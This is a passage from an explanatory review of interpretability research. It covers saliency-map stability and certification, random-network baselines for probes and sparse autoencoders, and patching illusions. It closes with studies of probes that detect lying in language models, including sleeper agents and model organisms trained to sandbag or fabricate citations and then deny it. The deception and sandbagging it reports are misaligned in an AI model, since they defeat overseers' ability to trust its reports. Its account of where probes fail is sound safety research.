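$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \lVert IG(x, x') \rVert_1$$

Here $x'$ is any image within a small distance of $x$, and $IG(x, x')$ uses integrated gradients to divide the change in error between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The penalty adds up the absolute values of these shares. If one pixel's share is +5 and another's is −5, the error does not change, but the penalty is 10. Adversarial training corresponds to the same formula with $\lambda = 1$ and a plain sum, in which the two shares cancel, so it can leave large changes in the explanation uncorrected.

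The researchers tested the penalty on digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. They searched for changes that disrupted each map and measured how many of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100, or of the top 1,000 for flowers. The last two columns show the version that adds the penalty to adversarial training:

| Data | Ordinary training: accuracy | Overlap | Adversarial training: accuracy | Overlap | With penalty: accuracy | Overlap |
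|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 99.2% | 46.6% | 98.4% | 62.6% | 98.3% | 72.5% |
| Clothing | 90.9% | 39.0% | 85.7% | 46.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 54.2% | 97.6% | 68.9% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 8.1% | 83.8% | 55.9% | 82.4% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training helped more here than in the test by Levine and colleagues, who used a different set of top pixels and a different limit on the image changes. The penalty improved the overlap further on all four collections. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points, but on three of the four collections most of that loss also occurred with adversarial training alone.

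Training also did not reduce the penalty as far as the researchers had hoped. On digits, a simpler version finished with an error of about 1 but a penalty of 10 to 20. Training became less stable in deeper networks, possibly because the method relies on second derivatives.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a higher learning rate can achieve much the same at almost no extra cost. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Large steps tend to keep a network from settling where its error curves sharply as the weights change. Under simplifying assumptions, Mehrpanah and colleagues show that this also lowers curvature with respect to the input. The table gives accuracy and the change in the gradient's direction under a deliberate search, where 0 is no change and 2 is a complete reversal:

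| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | Change | ViT-B/16: accuracy | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The penalty on large gradients made training about four times slower. None of these methods reduced accuracy, whereas *Robust Attribution Regularization* reported lower accuracy on every collection. Mehrpanah and colleagues may have avoided this loss because they trained large networks from scratch on a small collection, where methods that restrain a network often improve its accuracy on new images. They have not shown that the result holds for full ImageNet or for networks that start from existing weights.

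The gains often did not extend to explanations based on attention, and a higher learning rate could make those explanations less stable. Removing the requirement that attention weights add up to one solved this problem in some tests, but the result depended heavily on other design choices, and with this change developers could not reuse the weights of existing transformers.

### Guarantees for small changes

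All of these results come from searches, and a stronger search might find a more damaging change. A certificate is a calculated limit that holds for every change up to a given size. Levine and colleagues certify the overlap between the top $K$ pixels before and after a change. They make many noisy copies of an image and give each pixel a score $\bar h$, the share of copies in which it is among the most important pixels.

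These averages cannot change abruptly, because two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest score, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\rho$ the largest allowed distance between the images. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels are guaranteed to stay there if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

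$\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The factor of 2 allows for one pixel's score falling while another's rises. Suppose $K = 4$, the third-highest score is 0.90 and $\rho$ is a quarter of $\sigma$. The left-hand side is then 0.78. If the fifth-highest score is no more than 0.78, at least three of the top four pixels will stay in the top four.

In practice the scores are estimated from noisy copies of the image, and a useful guarantee requires many copies. With 50 copies of an ImageNet photograph, each score could be off by 0.395, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 before the method could guarantee their order. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduced the possible error to 0.031. Even then, only the version with marks of 0 and 1 had a useful guarantee, not ordinary SmoothGrad. The guarantees hold with 95% probability.

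The certificates also cover only tiny changes. On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues set the limit $\rho$ to 0.03, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale already exceeds this. The searches that first disrupted saliency maps could change every colour value by 8, a total distance of about 12.2, or about 400 times the certified limit. The certificates don't guarantee that a map is stable beyond that limit, though it may well be, and Levine and colleagues found their certificates overcautious for larger changes.

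A more recent method, from *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), certifies individual pixels. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel ranks in the top group in clearly more than 75% of noisy copies, and as unimportant if it falls outside the group just as often. Other pixels are left undecided. At the usual noise level of 0.15, the certificate holds for changes to the image up to a distance of 0.10, which is still small. Neither this method nor the earlier one changes the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. Both need extra computation and lose any finer ranking within the top group, and the newer one also leaves some pixels undecided.

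Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. When they computed maps directly for the input pixels of ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the model's output is high.

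### Stable but uninformative

An explanation that gives every pixel the same score for every image is perfectly stable, so nobody can manipulate it by changing an image, but it contains no information about the network.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this when they computed maps at the last layer of ResNet-18 that still preserves spatial position. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and these maps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels. But when the researchers combined four photographs into one image and asked for an explanation of one category, the maps were no better than chance at picking out the right photograph.

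A test of faithfulness should reject such maps, but the grid maps passed a common one, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether the network's confidence falls. Anani and colleagues suggest that confidence fell steeply because deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network regardless of where the object is.

Different tests of faithfulness can also contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes *comprehensiveness*, the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, from *sufficiency*, the drop after keeping only those features. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains either of two words, and the explanation for blocking a message with both words names only one. The filter would still block the message if that were the only word kept, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. But it would also block the message if that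 word were removed, so the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness. A third test checks whether the credits assigned to the features add up to the change in the output, but an explanation that divided the change equally among all the features would pass.

Of the methods Anani and colleagues compared, RISE and LRP had the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. This is evidence for choosing them, although the certified distances were small and other researchers have manipulated LRP maps with larger changes.

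Reducing a network's curvature should, in theory, improve both stability and faithfulness. An upper limit $L$ on the Hessian's size keeps the gradient from changing by more than $Lr$ within a distance $r$ of an image. It also limits the error in using the gradient to predict how a change $\delta$ of length up to $r$ will affect the output, which is one kind of faithfulness:

$$\big|\,g(x+\delta) - g(x) - \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta\,\big| \le \tfrac12 L r^2$$

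Halving $L$ halves both limits. This is a good reason to prefer training over smoothing the explanation afterwards, since the stable gradient then belongs to the network that makes the predictions. But this argument applies only to small changes, and neither of the two training comparisons above measured faithfulness. Retraining also produces a different network, so it cannot help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

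Another approach is to make the guarantee cover faithfulness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits, which are parts of a network proposed as explanations of its behaviour. With the rest of the network held at fixed values, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, not just the examples tested. A constant explanation could pass only if the network's output was also nearly constant there. But the complete network always passes, so the guarantee is informative only if the circuit is much smaller than the network.

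## Do probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits share the weaknesses of saliency maps?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a network, using tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuits. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that the researcher Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to set this work apart from saliency maps, which were attracting growing scepticism.

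Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuits share several weaknesses of saliency maps. Probes and SAEs can give convincing results on networks that have learned nothing, and different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. The main advance is that researchers now change a network's internal computation and observe the effect. This tests causes, which a saliency map cannot do, but it can also mislead.

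### Maps of an untrained network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its maps should look very different from the originals.

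Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar. But when the ranking also counted the sign of each credit, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map.

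In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Integrated gradients maps of these networks still clearly showed the shape of a digit, so an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to saliency maps without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single layer of small filters. In that network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and this pattern changes at edges even if the filters are random.

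A saliency map can therefore be stable because it depends only weakly on the network. In a 2020 noise test by Dombrowski and colleagues, guided backpropagation maps changed much less than gradient maps. Slight noise barely moves the edges in a photograph, so weak dependence on the network may explain some of this stability.

The randomisation test can also be too strict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient now passed the test. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. If an image has only one object, even a good map of a trained network may resemble the map of a random one. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, although the failure does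 show that a map's appearance is poor evidence about the network.

### Probes on random networks

Researchers found the same problem with probes at about the same time. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in some early studies, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had deliberately tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 will look significant by chance.

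To test a probe, a researcher trains it on the real network and then on $B$ copies with random weights. If $k$ of the random copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since $1/21$ is 4.8%. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe reads | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
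|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better at every layer | No significant difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

Probes do well on random networks because these networks still give each word its own list of numbers. A probe can learn that the numbers for "terrible" go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. For the place names, the researchers kept the trained starting representations of the words and randomised only the later layers. The starting representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still accounted for 38%.

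The right baseline for a probe depends on the claim. A probe that only needs to sort reviews is useful if it beats guessing. But if a researcher claims that BERT has learned to represent sentiment, the probe must also beat a probe trained on a random network. So must a probe meant to detect something the text does not reveal, such as whether a model believes its own statement.

### SAE features without learning

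Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each word in a trained model's input with random numbers, drawn anew each time the word appeared.

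An SAE has too many features to describe by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it. Heap and colleagues had a model with 70 billion weights describe 100 features from each SAE, based on texts in which each feature was active. The model then read texts with some words marked and judged, using only the description, whether the feature was active on those words. A feature counts as interpretable if these judgments are accurate.

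For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. An earlier study of single-layer transformers also found a clear difference, so the test can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

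$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activity on token $i$. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They were easy to describe because they were simple. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that a high interpretability score is not enough to show that they have.

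Features from a trained model can also mislead through feature absorption. SAE training penalises feature activity, which favours descriptions that use few features. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for "snake", and their directions are at right angles and have length 1. Using both for the word "snake" gives a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a penalty of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.4. Training therefore favours merging them, and the "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "snake".

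The reconstruction is equally accurate either way, so the usual measure of quality would not reveal the gap. An SAE feature that seemed to mean "deception" could miss a common type of deception for the same reason.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, reduced absorption by replacing 30% of the words in the training text with dots, which breaks up common word combinations. With 20 active features per token, this raised the absorption score, where 100 means no absorption, from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for the larger Gemma-2-2B. With 80 active features, Gemma's score fell slightly. Probes trained on the SAE features also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, but still did worse than probes trained directly on the activations.

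### A neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers can misread a single neuron if they look at text from only one source. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer followed a different pattern in each source. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

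Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron. The neuron was not unusual, since each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they produced the strongest activations. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

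The patterns in the sentences were real, but they revealed little about the neuron. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the same direction picks out a different pattern in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues name a third cause, the annotators' readiness to see patterns. One annotator found patterns in 56% of cases and another in 92%.

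Some directions did relate consistently to words. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs examined, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activity rose, in all four text collections. If the collections were independent, this would happen by chance in about one in 13 million pairs. The practical advice, which also applies to naming SAE features, is to check a proposed meaning on several kinds of text.

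### An intervention that opens an unused pathway

Activation patching changes a model's activations instead of only observing them. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activations of one component, and copies them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

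Researchers often want to find the exact direction in the activations that carries a feature. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they copy only the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this patch can change the output in the intended way even if the model doesn't normally use $v$ to carry the feature. In this illusion, $v$ combines a *disconnected* direction with a *dormant* one. Activations along the disconnected direction differ between the prompts, but nothing later in the model responds to them. The dormant direction could change the output, but activations along it are the same on both prompts.

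Suppose a layer's activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B, where the first number is the disconnected direction and the second the dormant one. The layer passes on only the second number. These are the results of patching from A into B:

| Direction patched | Activation after patching | Number passed on |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Disconnected, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
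| Dormant, (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Equal mixture, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either direction alone has no effect. Patching the mixture switches on the dormant direction because the two prompts differ along the disconnected one. The later layers then receive a 1 from this layer, which neither prompt would produce without the patch. The intervention changes the output, but through a pathway that the model was not using.

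Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model identifying which of two people a sentence referred to. When they ran an automated search for a direction with the desired effect, they found one in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the same illusion in experiments on factual recall. It may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls even when that layer does not seem to store the fact.

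Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the layer does carry the feature along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Their reason is that, according to their analysis, such directions seem to exist in nearly every layer of this type that lies between two components exchanging a feature.

The weakness resembles that of LIME and SHAP, which suppliers could fool because the explanations relied on artificial records. Patching can create activations that the model never produces by itself, and the model's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Researchers can check for this by experimenting on the surrounding components. Makelov and colleagues did so for another direction they found in the same task, in the running total that all layers read from and add to, and confirmed that the model used it. A successful patch is therefore good evidence when it agrees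 with what else researchers know about the computation, and weak evidence when it is only the best result of a search.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on luck or on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed or the selection of data.
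- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another.

The salmon result was an estimation error. Concluding that BERT has learned about sentiment because a probe can predict sentiment from its activations would be a mismatch between measurement and claim. Better statistics and random baselines can address much of this, but they don't solve non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

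To define it, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network. A question $q$ might be what the network would output if somebody set one activation to zero. The explanation's average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation of the permitted type has an equally low error. Whether it is therefore depends on which questions researchers ask and which explanations they allow, as well as on the network.

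Non-identifiability has two sources. One is *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. This mainly affects attribution methods, probes and SAEs. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects circuits and other causal methods.

### When outputs leave the explanation open

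The paper presents manipulable attributions as a case of underspecification. Dombrowski and colleagues could change an image's saliency map at will while the model's output stayed nearly the same, so the output does not determine the map.

This is convincing for altered models, such as $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ with two features that are always equal, because the two models give the same output on all real data. It is less convincing for altered photographs, because the gradient maps of two slightly different images can both be correct. The maps become misleading when someone presents the slopes as the reason for the prediction, because slopes don't measure that.

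*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. As before, complete means that the credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

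The problem arises even in models with only one input. Suppose two such models have a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first returns its input unchanged. The second model's output rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.75 and then falls steadily, passing through 1 at an input of 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires a credit of 1 in both cases. But if the input rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.8. If the input is an applicant's income, we can't tell from a positive credit whether earning more would help.

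The theorem extends this to any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling. No rule based only on the credits can do better than random guessing across all the models in question. It rests on two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
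- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces that behave as required near the input and bend elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the credits mislead for a typical trained network. However, in tests on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods can also fail on average. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly describes the effect of very small changes to a feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the theorem by citing it as a result about all attribution methods. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again.

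*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, which applies to rankings of correlated features. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ again show why. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, even though both models make the same predictions. A ranking that is the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the features tied.

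### When two mechanisms do the same job

Access to a network's internals would settle which of those two models a supplier is using. It may not settle which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The table shows how each circuit does on this test, and what it predicts if somebody sets one unit to 1 while the input is 0:

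| Units in the circuit | Correct on normal inputs | Prediction if $A$ is set to 1 | Prediction if $B$ is set to 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $A$ | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | – | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ tie, and both are incomplete. Setting the units one at a time rules out both. More interventions can therefore solve the problem, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which ones they need.

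The paper reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It also discusses causal abstraction, in which researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of a network's activations, and check whether changing the activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts. According to the paper, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find such a match in random networks. A flexible enough matching procedure can therefore find a match even when the network lacks the algorithm's structure.

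The two results show that intervening on a network doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Interventions still differ from saliency maps, because a failed intervention can rule out a specific claim about the network's mechanism.

### How much was rediscovery?

Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP) complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were reinventing old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why. In 2020, most interpretability research on images relied on saliency maps, so Olah's plan to reverse-engineer a network's circuits was new to that field. NLP researchers had already spent several years studying neurons, attention and probes, and had held a popular workshop on interpretability since 2018. When Olah's colleagues and others turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals.

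The two groups rarely met. Many newcomers came from outside NLP because they worried AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared their work mostly on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up AI development. Reading lists in popular introductions to the field often started with papers from 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers did not know the other community existed. The groups have since grown closer, and some NLP researchers have adopted the "mechanistic" label.

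The complaint is fair for much of the work on probes and single neurons. NLP researchers had already learned that probes need baselines, and that a property a probe can read from a model may play no part in the model's output. They were also the first to apply activation patching to language models. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation test in 2018, but Heap and colleagues still had to argue in 2025 that SAE researchers should routinely use random baselines.

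It is less fair as a description of the whole field. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with moving from studying single attention heads, the units that carry information between words, to studying how pairs of heads work together. Makelov and colleagues, who identified the patching illusion, were themselves mechanistic researchers. Their illusion could not have arisen with saliency maps, because saliency maps don't change a network's activations.

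## How well do probes detect deception in language models?

Probes detect most of the lies that researchers instruct a model to tell, but results are mixed for models trained to hide something. Two studies from 2026 tested probes on several of the same models and reached very different conclusions. In June, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that on these models probes lost half or more of their advantage over guessing. In October, the research organisation FAR.AI found that probes trained on much more data could often tell a false denial from a true one. Neither group trained its models to evade the probes, so the results don't show how well probes would work on models that were.

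### Early results

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that probes could detect models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on deceptive replies from the language model Llama 3.3 70B and found AUROCs between 96% and 99.9%. With a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

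A replication in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) lowered one of these figures. The original code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each reply by its average score. This made the threshold too low to keep false positives at 1%. With the threshold corrected, recall (the share of deceptive replies that the probe caught) fell from 96% to 73.2% on a collection of role-play scenarios.

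Apollo Research, which developed the 2025 probes, also noted that the probes gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception. The probes may therefore have partly detected text about deception rather than deceptive text. If so, a false positive rate measured on ordinary chat would underestimate the rate for honest conversations in which deception comes up.

### When is a false answer a lie?

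A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Suppose developers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to say so by reflex. The model would give the same answer in all three cases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares reflexive deception to a stick insect's camouflage, which misleads observers without the insect planning it. To show that a model deceives strategically, researchers need evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

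Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that none came with enough evidence about what the models believe to support strong claims about lie detection. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). If a probe misses a false statement by such a model, the probe may have failed, or the model may not have been lying.

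One common way to find out what a model believes is to ask it the same question without any pressure to lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used this method while collecting about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. When another language model reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. A model that is unsure of an answer may give a different one the second time without having lied.

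Researchers can also ask a model about itself, but some models give unreliable answers. Llama 3.3 70B is the most common basis for these model organisms. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, it falsely confessed on four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

Testing a lie detector is also circular in a way that better labels cannot fix. Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both point out that showing a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies they can expose in some other way, and these may be easier to detect.

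### Instructed lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and about a trillion weights answered trivia questions under instructions that led them to be honest or to lie. The instructions included direct orders, role-play and pressure. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without such instructions.

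For the second kind, they trained 13 model organisms based on two versions of the language model Qwen. One made up citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. Each organism mentioned its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning, the text that some models produce before answering, but denied it in its answer.

The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of the organisms acted on the belief in unfamiliar tasks. One organism that had learned the user was female chose the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. In such tasks, the organisms with beliefs about gender acted on them 60% of the time for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming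 on 94% of the unfamiliar questions.

The study compared four detectors:

- The *Apollo probe*, based on the 2025 design, averages its readings over the model's answer. It learns from statements of fact that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive.
- The *did-you-lie probe*, which was new, reads the activations at the point where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it has just lied.
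- The *unrelated-questions classifier* does not use activations. After the model's answer, researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the log-probabilities (logprobs) that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- The *judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning.

All four detectors tended to detect instructed lies more accurately in more capable models. The rank correlation between accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

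The trained organisms were much harder for the first three detectors. Cooney and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares the organisms with instructed lies by the models they were based on:

| Detector | Instructed lies: balanced accuracy | AUROC | Trained organisms: balanced accuracy | AUROC |
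|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 91% | 52% | 75% |
| Did-you-lie probe | 81% | 87% | 65% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 93% | 50% | 62% |

The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 75%, but its balanced accuracy was close to the 50% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm. This was partly because the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it did not suit these conversations. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, but not all of it, because the AUROC fell too.

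The judge's balanced accuracy on the organisms was 82%. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning. Even so, the judge scored lower than the 95% and 97% it reached on instructed lies by the two original Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues also tested the probes on an original Qwen model, which they instructed to believe something about the user's gender and deny it. The Apollo probe again had a balanced accuracy of only 50%, so it could not detect this kind of lie even in a model with no special training. The did-you-lie probe reached 85%, which suggests that it did badly on the gender organisms because of how training had changed them. Cooney and colleagues had trained a separate probe for each organism, so the poor result was not due to using a probe made for a different model.

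### More data and larger probes

In the FAR.AI study *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoided much of the labelling problem by training probes mainly on *contextual* falsehoods, in which the model contradicts something earlier in the conversation. For instance, it might report that a test passed when the test's output shows that it failed. Anyone who reads the conversation can label a contextual falsehood, but labelling an *introspective* one, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires knowledge of the particular model. The researchers tested whether the probes could also detect introspective falsehoods.

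Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About three-quarters are existing examples with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up may be honest or deceptive, so a "yes" is only sometimes a lie, and a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgments as the standard.

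The study compared four probe designs, which all used activations from six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes, one for each layer, and has about 31,000 parameters for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The *axial probe* makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents a falsehood. It is a small transformer that combines information from different layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange, and it has about 7.6 million parameters for the same model.

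Hollinsworth and colleagues often scored an answer by inserting both possible replies to the follow-up question and subtracting one probe reading from the other. If a conversation's topic raises both readings by the same amount, the subtraction removes that effect.

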